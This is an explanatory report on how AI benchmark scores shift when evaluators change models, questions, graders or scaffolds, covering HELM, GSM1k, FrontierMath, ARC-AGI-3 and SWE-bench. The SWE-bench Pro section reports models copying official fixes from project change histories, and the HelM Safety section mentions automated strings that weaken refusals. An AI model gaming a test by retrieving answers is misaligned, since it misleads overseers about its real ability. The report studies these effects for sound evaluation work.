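*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, May 2024) compares developers' own MMLU scores with HELM's for 25 models. Mai and Liang tested every model on all 57 subjects, with the same five worked examples per subject. These are some of the results, in percent.

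| | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5 | 77.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 66.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

MMLU has so many questions that sampling error is below half a point, so the larger gaps between HELM's scores and the developers' must have other causes. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 open-weight models scored 0.5 points higher on average, despite Mistral 7B's drop. These differences are enough to change rankings, as Claude 2.1 leads Qwen1.5 72B by 1 point in the developers' figures but trails it by 3.9 in HELM's.

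Mai and Liang point out that developers used non-standard prompts, or published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. The GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers also report results for private snapshots, so part of GPT-4's 4-point difference may come from testing a different model.

Their clearest example is Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a more elaborate method in which the model writes out its reasoning, and 86.4% for GPT-4, using an ordinary five-example prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which puts it 2.7 points behind GPT-4 instead of 3.6 points ahead.

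Testing models with a common method makes their scores comparable, but it can still understate some models' performance. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) lists four MMLU-Pro scores for Qwen2.5 72B: 55.3% from HELM, 51.4% and 71.6% from two other leaderboards, and 58.1% from the model's developer. HELM's score is only 3 points above its score for the 7B version, a suspiciously small gap for a model ten times the size.

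### When one prompt does not suit every model

The standard prompt may explain part of the closed models' lower scores. It gives five worked examples followed by an unanswered question, which suits a base model because it continues the text. But the closed models were mostly assistants, which tend to reply in sentences.

Mai and Liang had to rewrite the standard prompt for Claude 2 because Anthropic's interface returned an error unless the prompt followed the company's format for a conversation between a human and an assistant. Claude 3 accepted the prompt but answered in full sentences where the grader expected a letter. They fixed this by adding the instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

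Both changes were sensible. Without the second, the test would have measured Claude 3's formatting more than its knowledge. But the Claude scores come from slightly different conditions, and the comparison doesn't show how much the changes affected them.

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, faced the same problem on a wider range of tests. For generation tasks, they added instructions to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, but still penalised correct answers in the wrong format. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which they attribute to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well. This difference matters if a program has to read the answers, but it is a poor guide to which model knows more.

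Reasoning models made common conditions even harder to maintain. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry switched off reasoning and excluded models that do not allow this. When they applied the same rule to business tasks in *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (May 2026), it excluded the Gemini 3 models. The remaining models were tested under the same conditions, but readers could not learn how they compared with some of the strongest models available.

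### Which older models carried over

After 2022, CRFM moved to smaller and more specialised leaderboards. HELM Lite dropped the most expensive parts of the original grid (now called HELM Classic), along with measurements that need a model's word probabilities, which many newer interfaces don't provide. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) used five tests of harmful or biased behaviour. HELM Capabilities added harder general tests, and *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) tested models on inputs of up to about 128,000 words.

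The table compares each launch list with the one before it, starting from the 30 models of 2022.

| Leaderboard | Models at launch | Carried over | Dropped, among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, December 2023 | 31 | text-davinci-002 | BLOOM, OPT, T5, GPT-3 davinci |
| Safety, late 2024 | 24 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | text-davinci-002, GPT-4 0613, Claude 2.1, Llama 2 |
| Capabilities, March 2025 | 22 | Llama 3.1 in three sizes, Mistral 7B v0.3, Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3, Llama 3, Command-R |
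| Long Context, September 2025 | 11 | Nova Pro, Nova Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek v3 |

No model appears in every list. The only survivor from 2022, text-davinci-002, was gone by the next leaderboard.

Some model names make it unclear whether Safety and Capabilities tested the same model. Both include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but as different snapshots, so these do not count as shared models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may count, because the Capabilities launch list gives the June 2024 snapshot that Safety also used, but the table of overall results gives the October one. There is similar confusion between Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B.

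CRFM generally chose models that were strong or prominent at the time, which makes old ones less likely to be kept. Long Context also needed models that accept long inputs. Its models accept at least 300,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the questions would have been too long for a model with a much shorter limit.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick comes closest to appearing on all the later leaderboards. It is on Long Context and HELM Arabic, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) includes it among the results from version 1.16.0 of Safety. On Safety, it can be compared with a few models from 2023, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613. None of the 30 models from 2022 was on Safety at its launch, so a comparison with those models also has to use Lite, where GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 was run on the same tests as text-davinci-002.

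#### Overlap from adding newer models

The lists of models at launch understate the overlap between leaderboards, because CRFM kept adding newer models to existing ones. According to Stanford CRFM's *Releases*, later versions of Classic added results for Cohere Command, Jurassic-2, Luminous, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, and models from all of these families are also on Lite. Safety also grew from its 24 models at launch. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists 81 test subjects in the version 1.17.0 data for one of Safety's five tests.

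Mai and Attia could compare whole rankings because they picked their models from the current Capabilities leaderboard. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.90. This suggests that mostly the same models do well on long inputs as on general tests, but the comparison included only strong performers, so it provides no evidence about weak ones.

Safety and AIR-Bench, another CRFM safety leaderboard, overlap the most. They covered the same 24 models when Safety launched, so an evaluator can use all 24 to estimate a link between their scores. The launch versions of Lite and Safety share only GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613, and one model is not enough to estimate the slope of a link.

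#### What a shared set can reveal

Kaiyom and colleagues also ran nine models on two versions of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The second version adds strings of text that an automated search found to weaken models' refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, scores fell by an average of 26%. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 0.913 to 0.625, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.849 to 0.765, which reversed their ranking. Evaluators who had run only new models on the second version, and estimated older models' scores by subtracting a standard penalty from their first-version scores, would have missed this reversal.

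### Comparing across versions

Even when the same model appears more than once, its headline scores may not be comparable. Classic and Lite ranked models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports that Classic had 37 models in version 0.2.2 and gained seven in the next version. A model that beat 27 of the 36 others on every test would have had a win rate of 75%. If all seven new models beat it on every test, its win rate would drop to 63%, even though its answers had not changed. Xu and colleagues gave this dependence on which other models are included as one reason for switching to the mean score. They also noted that tiny differences in score can turn a win into a loss.

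The number of runs also changed. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* specifies three runs for Classic before version 0.2.4, each with different worked examples, and one run from that version on. Later Classic scores are therefore noisier than earlier ones.

HELM's design is thus strong for comparing models at one date. Readers can see whether one model outdid another on a given leaderboard under known conditions, and they can inspect the prompts and responses. The design is weaker for measuring progress from 2022 to 2026, because CRFM never committed to a set of models that would take every new test, and in places only one shared model links one launch list to the next. Adding five or six models from the previous list each time, both strong and weak, would have made these links much more useful.

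### Corrections and the end of new evaluations

CRFM corrected the grid when it found mistakes. In version 0.2.4 of Classic, it fixed a bug that ran all the acceptable answers together as one when a worked example in the prompt had several. It then corrected the results of the Jurassic-2 and Palmyra model families on the four affected scenarios.

In an erratum of 3 June 2026, Mai and colleagues report a more basic error in HELM Arabic. Version 1.0.0 left out the passages for reading questions in two of its seven tests, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, so models had to answer without them. Version 2.0.0 corrects this, and some scores changed slightly.

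The erratum does not state how the new scores were produced. Re-scoring the stored answers could not have been enough, because they came from prompts without the passage, so the affected questions needed a re-run. The other five tests did not need one. The original post still gives the uncorrected version 1.0.0 results.

Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* for HELM took effect on 1 June 2026. Volunteers keep the code and leaderboards available, but CRFM will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. It warns that existing tests may stop working if providers retire models or change their interfaces in incompatible ways.

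Outsiders can still run newer models with HELM's open code and compare them with the published results if they can reproduce the old conditions, including the graders. HELM Safety's scores on four of its five tests come from two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and an evaluator without access to both cannot grade a new model the same way. Instead, the evaluator can have a new judge grade the older models' stored answers alongside the new model's, even if the older models no longer run.

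## Older models re-tested on fresh or corrected questions

HELM's leaderboards changed models and tests together, so it is hard to tell whether an old score was wrong or the new test was just different. A narrower design changes only the questions and keeps the same models and prompts. Evaluators have used it to look for scores that were too high because models had seen the questions or too low because the questions were faulty.

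Contamination, the leak of test questions into a model's training data, lets the model repeat answers it couldn't have worked out. A contaminated model should do worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and the size of the drop suggests how inflated its original score was.

The inference only works if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, the prompts and grading are the same, and the new questions haven't leaked in turn. With the same prompts and no leak, a model's drop is

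drop = L + D + ε

Here L is how much the model gained from having seen the old questions, D is the extra difficulty of the new ones, and ε is chance. A single model's drop in score isn't enough to separate L from D. Testing several models helps, because harder questions should lower the scores of similarly strong models by about the same amount, while contamination varies from model to model.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a school maths test

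The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The models in it are now several generations old. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a private substitute for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

Zhang and colleagues matched the difficulty of their problems to GSM8K mainly by counting steps. An annotator saw three GSM8K problems that take a given number of arithmetic operations and wrote a new problem that takes the same number, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The researchers then cut the set to 1,205 so that the answers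 were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

People could barely tell GSM8K and GSM1k problems apart. Annotators asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier, though 14 people are too few to be sure. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they consider too old to have seen GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. This check is weak at least for GPT-2, because its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set and so had almost no room to drop.

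#### Which models dropped

The results table covers 63 models, all tested with the same kind of prompt on both sets. Yi-6B-Chat dropped the most, from 43.7% to 35.7%. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed little or no drop. The most useful comparison is between models with about the same score on the original set (scores in percent).

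| | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7 | 80.6 | −1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2 | 79.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

A harder test can't easily explain why one of the five fell by 7 points and another rose by 2, since it would have lowered all five scores. Chance can't explain the overall pattern either. By the paper's z-scores, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k at the 5% level and 2 did significantly better, whereas chance alone would produce one or two of each.

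A model with an inflated score can still be able to reason. Phi-2's score dropped 6 points on GSM1k, but it still solved half of the problems, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Whether a single model's score looks inflated can depend on the prompt, even when both question sets use the same one. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math 7B RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, which shows no drop. With a second prompt it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, one of the largest drops in the study. The first prompt probably hid the drop by producing answers in a format the grader couldn't parse. For an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the drop grew from half a point to 3.5 points with the second prompt. Zhang and colleagues find that the same model families look inflated under both prompts, so conclusions about families are safer than conclusions about single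 models.

Fresh questions changed individual models' scores more than they changed the measured progress between models. Llama 3 8B scored 36 points higher than Llama 2 7B on GSM8K and 33 points higher on GSM1k, which uses fresh questions. The difference between the two gains is within the margin of error.

#### Contamination is only part of the cause

Zhang and colleagues checked whether leaked questions caused the drops by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

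The size of a model's drop did not always match the probability it assigned to the GSM8K text. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability but hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Either could inflate a score even if no benchmark questions leaked into the training data.

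Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, although they had to send the questions to providers to test closed models. They held back some extra problems in case of a leak and promised to publish everything by June 2025. GSM1k was therefore a fair test of the 2024 panel, but evaluators can't assume it is fresh for models trained since then.

### Giving old and new models the same practice

Fresh questions can't detect preparation that helps equally on old and new questions. A developer who trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice exams will raise its score on new multiple-choice exams as well as old ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They argue that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it, though they don't regard it as cheating.

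They tested 56 base models and split them at November 2023, because from about then developers' reports mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training run. Moving the date by a few months didn't change the findings. To compare the two groups at equal training compute, they fitted

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + G·N

A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so G is the newer models' advantage over older models with the same compute.

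Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. The training data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The table gives G in percentage points.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
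| Older models with extra training against the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Both of these groups after equal training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' advantage nearly disappeared, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The lower half of the table shows a check on the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of older models on the task, which created a gap slightly larger than the one between generations. Equal training then removed that gap too.

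They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage in the usual format, where the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models were well ahead when the same questions listed the answers as lettered options, as MMLU does. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so familiarity with multiple-choice questions better explains their lead.

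#### What this says about progress between generations

The experiment casts doubt on the claim that developers got much better at turning a given amount of compute into knowledge or mathematical skill. On these two tests, most of the apparent improvement seems to have come from preparing models for the type of question. Newer models often use more compute too, but G leaves out the gains from that, so the experiment doesn't cast doubt on them.

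The finding is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. Practising the multiple-choice format teaches a model little about law or chemistry, but training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach it maths. If newer models had learned to solve word problems during their original training, giving every model the same practice would let older models catch up and hide a real difference between the models as released. Users don't care whether a model's skill came from the main training run or from practice problems, but anyone extrapolating a trend should, because developers can make the gain from practising one type of question only once.

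Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results on five further benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Their analysis covers benchmarks that mattered between 2022 and 2024, before reasoning models, so it would be risky to assume the effect is the same size in current agents.

### Corrections made in 2026

Faulty questions usually lower scores, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as mistakes. Suppose that a share w of the questions can't be passed as graded and that a model would solve a share p of the sound ones. Its score is then (1 − w)p. With w = 0.3, no model can score above 70%, and two models that would solve 10% and 60% of the sound questions score 7% and 42%. The stronger model loses 18 points and the weaker one loses 3. This shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 35, so faulty questions flatten a trend as well as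 lowering it.

Costa points out that a repaired benchmark still needs to be linked to the old version. The maintainers of four prominent benchmarks faced this problem in 2026 and handled older models in different ways.

#### FrontierMath: new scores for selected models

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), staff corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total.

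Epoch AI then "backfilled" scores on the new version for a selection of notable models, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts. Scores rose and the ranking stayed broadly similar. It is unclear from the posts whether Epoch re-ran the models or re-scored their stored answers. Models submit each answer as a short Python function, so re-scoring is enough where only the reference answer changed, but the model has to answer again if the wording of the problem changed.

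Unlike METR's revision, which mixed repaired tasks with new ones, this update added no problems. If an unchanged model scores higher on the new version by more than chance would explain, the old version had understated its ability on the remaining problems, or the removed problems had lowered its score. Such a gain is about the most direct evidence possible of an error in an earlier assessment.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, but none of the seven that Epoch AI removed. Removing those seven raises its score from 40% to 47%. If it also gains credit for six of the 12 corrected problems, its score is 60%. A trend line that joins old scores for early models to new scores for later ones would make this whole increase look like progress. Using the backfilled scores avoids the problem, but any model without a new score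 must be left off the line.

Earlier claims about the models' limits may also need revision. Epoch AI had found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and estimated that less than 70% were within reach of models at the time. Some of the rest may have been out of reach only because the answer key was wrong.

#### ARC-AGI-3: a new scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions. Its April 2026 correction mainly changed the scoring rule. According to The Decoder, the score is based on the squared ratio between the number of actions a model needs and the number a human needs. The human baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players.

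ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky choice early in a game could set a baseline that later players had no fair chance of matching. The new rule bases it on the median player instead. It also raises the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer spoils the score of an otherwise excellent game.

For example, suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 20 actions, the median player in 30 and a model in 60. The model's score for that level rises from (20/60)², or 11%, to (30/60)², or 25%, assuming ARC Prize kept the squaring. A model that never finishes a level scores zero under either rule.

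ARC Prize can apply the new rule to old runs without playing the games again, because a replay stores every action. It calls the net effect, half a percentage point for both humans and AI, marginal. That is true for humans, but frontier AI scored only 0.26% at launch (ARC Prize, 2026), so half a point is almost twice its original score. The effect also can't be half a point for every model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, both below that, presumably under the new rule.

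Comparing GPT-5.5's 0.43% with the 0.26% from launch therefore does not reliably show progress. A reliable comparison would require the launch models' scores under the new rule. A change of this size would matter much less at higher scores.

Re-scoring old replays may not be enough for the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day as the new rule. If the update changed how a game plays, old replays of that game are from a different test. The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from a separate, semi-private set.

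#### SWE-bench Verified: old scores left as they were

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks from public projects, and a model passes a task if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. It is a corrected version of SWE-bench that OpenAI produced in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that require a particular implementation or check for features the task description never mentions. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description.

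That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could not pass any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so part of the apparent slowdown may come from models running out of tasks they could pass.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or about 6 points on a 500-task benchmark. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the tasks, and each reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

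OpenAI didn't publish re-scored results with the audit. It stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, so the old trend still contains both errors. Re-scoring models on the sound tasks would take little work, since it needs only a record of which tasks each model passed. A model that passed 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the 82 faulty ones, would go from 80% to 88% (369 of 418).

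But the result would be biased, because OpenAI looked for faults only among tasks that o3 often failed. Dropping the faulty tasks it found would inflate the scores of o3 and models with similar weaknesses. The audit would also miss most tests that are too lenient, because o3 would have passed them. Correcting the trend fairly would require auditing all 500 tasks or a random sample of them.

#### SWE-bench Pro: a replacement with the same problem

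OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, again without publishing re-scored results for older models.

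If 27.4% to 34.1% of the tasks are broken, only 66% to 73% are sound, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 8 to 14 percentage points from passes on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%, which isn't enough to explain all the extra passes. On the other broken tasks, models may have correctly guessed an unstated requirement or found the official repair.

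There is evidence that some models found the repair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) describes an experiment in which the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the repair in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the change history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

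If both figures describe the same runs, repairs that Opus 4.8 retrieved accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the repairs. Counting how often a model copies an answer therefore greatly overstates how inflated its score is, and measuring the inflation requires running the model again without access to the answers.

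*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the Center for AI Safety's runs of models going back to GPT-4o, all under one setup. Anyone with the list of broken tasks and each model's per-task results could correct the trend by recomputing it on the sound tasks alone.

### Memorised questions and narrow practice

If an old model scores 7 points lower on fresh questions of equal difficulty, it may have memorised some of the old questions. Or its developer may have trained it on thousands of problems that imitate the old benchmark's wording and structure so closely that the skill doesn't fully carry over to problems by other writers. Either would produce the same drop. Math-Shepherd's result looks more like the second, but Zhang and colleagues could infer this only from indirect evidence.

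Developers' own checks for leaks mostly address the first case. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a search can find a paraphrased question, but it isn't designed to remove ordinary practice on the same type of task, which many developers would consider legitimate.

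Dates can rule out memorisation more firmly. Epoch AI tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and reports that every solution found so far came after the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it has evaluated. The models can't have memorised those solutions, though they may have trained on many similar proofs.

The two experimental designs could be combined to separate the effects of memorised questions from those of unequal practice. Evaluators would test a panel of models on the old and the fresh questions, give every model the same training on that type of problem, and test them on both sets again. If scores were still lower on the fresh questions, that would point to memorisation, but if the gap disappeared, it would point to differences in practice. The practice problems would have to resemble both sets equally, or the training could create a gap.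 Outsiders could do this properly only with open-weight models, because they can't control how a provider trains a closed one.

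## Older models re-tested with new tools, prompts and graders

Evaluators can also keep the same questions and change how they run or grade the model. For example, a dated snapshot might pass 30% of a set of tasks in January and 45% in June, after the evaluators have given it a better scaffold. The model is the same, but the estimate of what it can do has changed. If the January report concluded that the model was too weak for some job, the June result may overturn that conclusion.

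The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator gets from a model and the best performance anyone could get from it without training a new one. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because someone may later find a better method. The improvement from re-running a model with better methods is therefore only a lower bound on the gap.

Some rises in score aren't evidence of a gap. If evaluators try ten scaffolds on the test tasks and report the best result, chance alone will push the score up. METR reduces this risk by choosing scaffolds on its separate development set. A scaffold can also do part of the work. For example, one with a hand-written maze solver will raise almost any model's score on mazes. If the only claim in the January report was that the model passed 30% of the tasks with a particular scaffold, that claim is still correct.

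### Early estimates of the gap

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three co-authors reviewed the evidence on five kinds of improvement to finished models: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data for further training. The gains were measured on different tests, so they converted each one into the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

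The review includes no new experiments, and its conversion assumes that the effect of compute on each benchmark is known. The models are also long out of date. But the review shows that a safety assessment can stop being accurate even if the model doesn't change, because many people besides the developer can afford the improvements.

In 2024, METR tried to measure the gap directly by testing agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a set of METR's autonomy tasks. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved the agents' performance more than METR's work on scaffolds did. But further training changes the model's parameters, so that gain doesn't show that evaluators had underestimated the earlier version.

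### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

Critics of METR's time horizons often argue that its general-purpose scaffolds limit models' performance. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and have optimised them for their own models. If the same models performed much better in these products, METR's published horizons would be too short.

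METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes re-testing two models on the 1.1 task suite with different scaffolds. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. METR then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

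Claude Code did not do significantly better than ReAct, nor did Codex do significantly better than Triframe. In METR's bootstrap samples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. GPT-5 may have done better with Triframe, METR's own scaffold, but a lead in about 85% of samples falls short of the usual standard for significance.

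A rival's scaffold can easily score poorly because it was set up badly, so METR looked for tasks where the products did much worse and read the transcripts. In some runs, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored those runs. METR also suspected that 8 million tokens were too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, whose score was still rising near the limit. A further run with 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate.

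The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because people normally check in while using them, whereas METR's tasks run with no one present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a short report and an offer to do more, although there was no user to respond. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as weak at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. In several other runs, it used most of its limited queries on a script that never printed the answers.

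The result supports METR's existing series, as do its less formal trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also showed no major improvement. It doesn't establish that the scaffolds are equally good, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon is wide enough to hide a moderate difference. METR also used plain GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI tuned for its product. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. That is reassuring about the overall results, but a doubling would still represent over four months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time.

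### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

The choice of scaffold mattered far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which calls a scaffold a "harness", originally gave every model the same minimal one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with that harness.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders trace much of this low score to how the harness handled the model's memory. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

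The re-run used two settings that OpenAI uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

The model and the games were the same, so the difference measures an elicitation gap in the earlier test. Bigio and Sanders work for the developer and had an obvious interest in the outcome. They also report the two settings only in combination, which leaves open how much each contributed. (Compaction changes the length of the history too, because their limit was 175,000 tokens instead of characters, though they say the two are similar for this game text.)

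François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it tolerable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

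#### Two scores on one day

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes for itself, and a Provider Adapter harness, which adds retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, by the amount of reasoning the testers requested.

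| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in each column, but they come from different effort levels. With effort held constant, the harness adds 36 points at the maximum setting, 45 at high and about 80 at low, so there is no single harness effect to subtract. ARC Prize's testing policy specifies one run per score, so chance may explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

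Older models took the test on the minimal Standard harness, so only Astra's score on that harness is comparable with theirs. The comparison that circulated instead set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this mixes two harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which makes the gap 55 points rather than 92.

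ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives another older score, 30.16% for Opus 5 in July, when ARC Prize had time to run the model only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, but the two companies' "high" settings may not involve similar amounts of reasoning.

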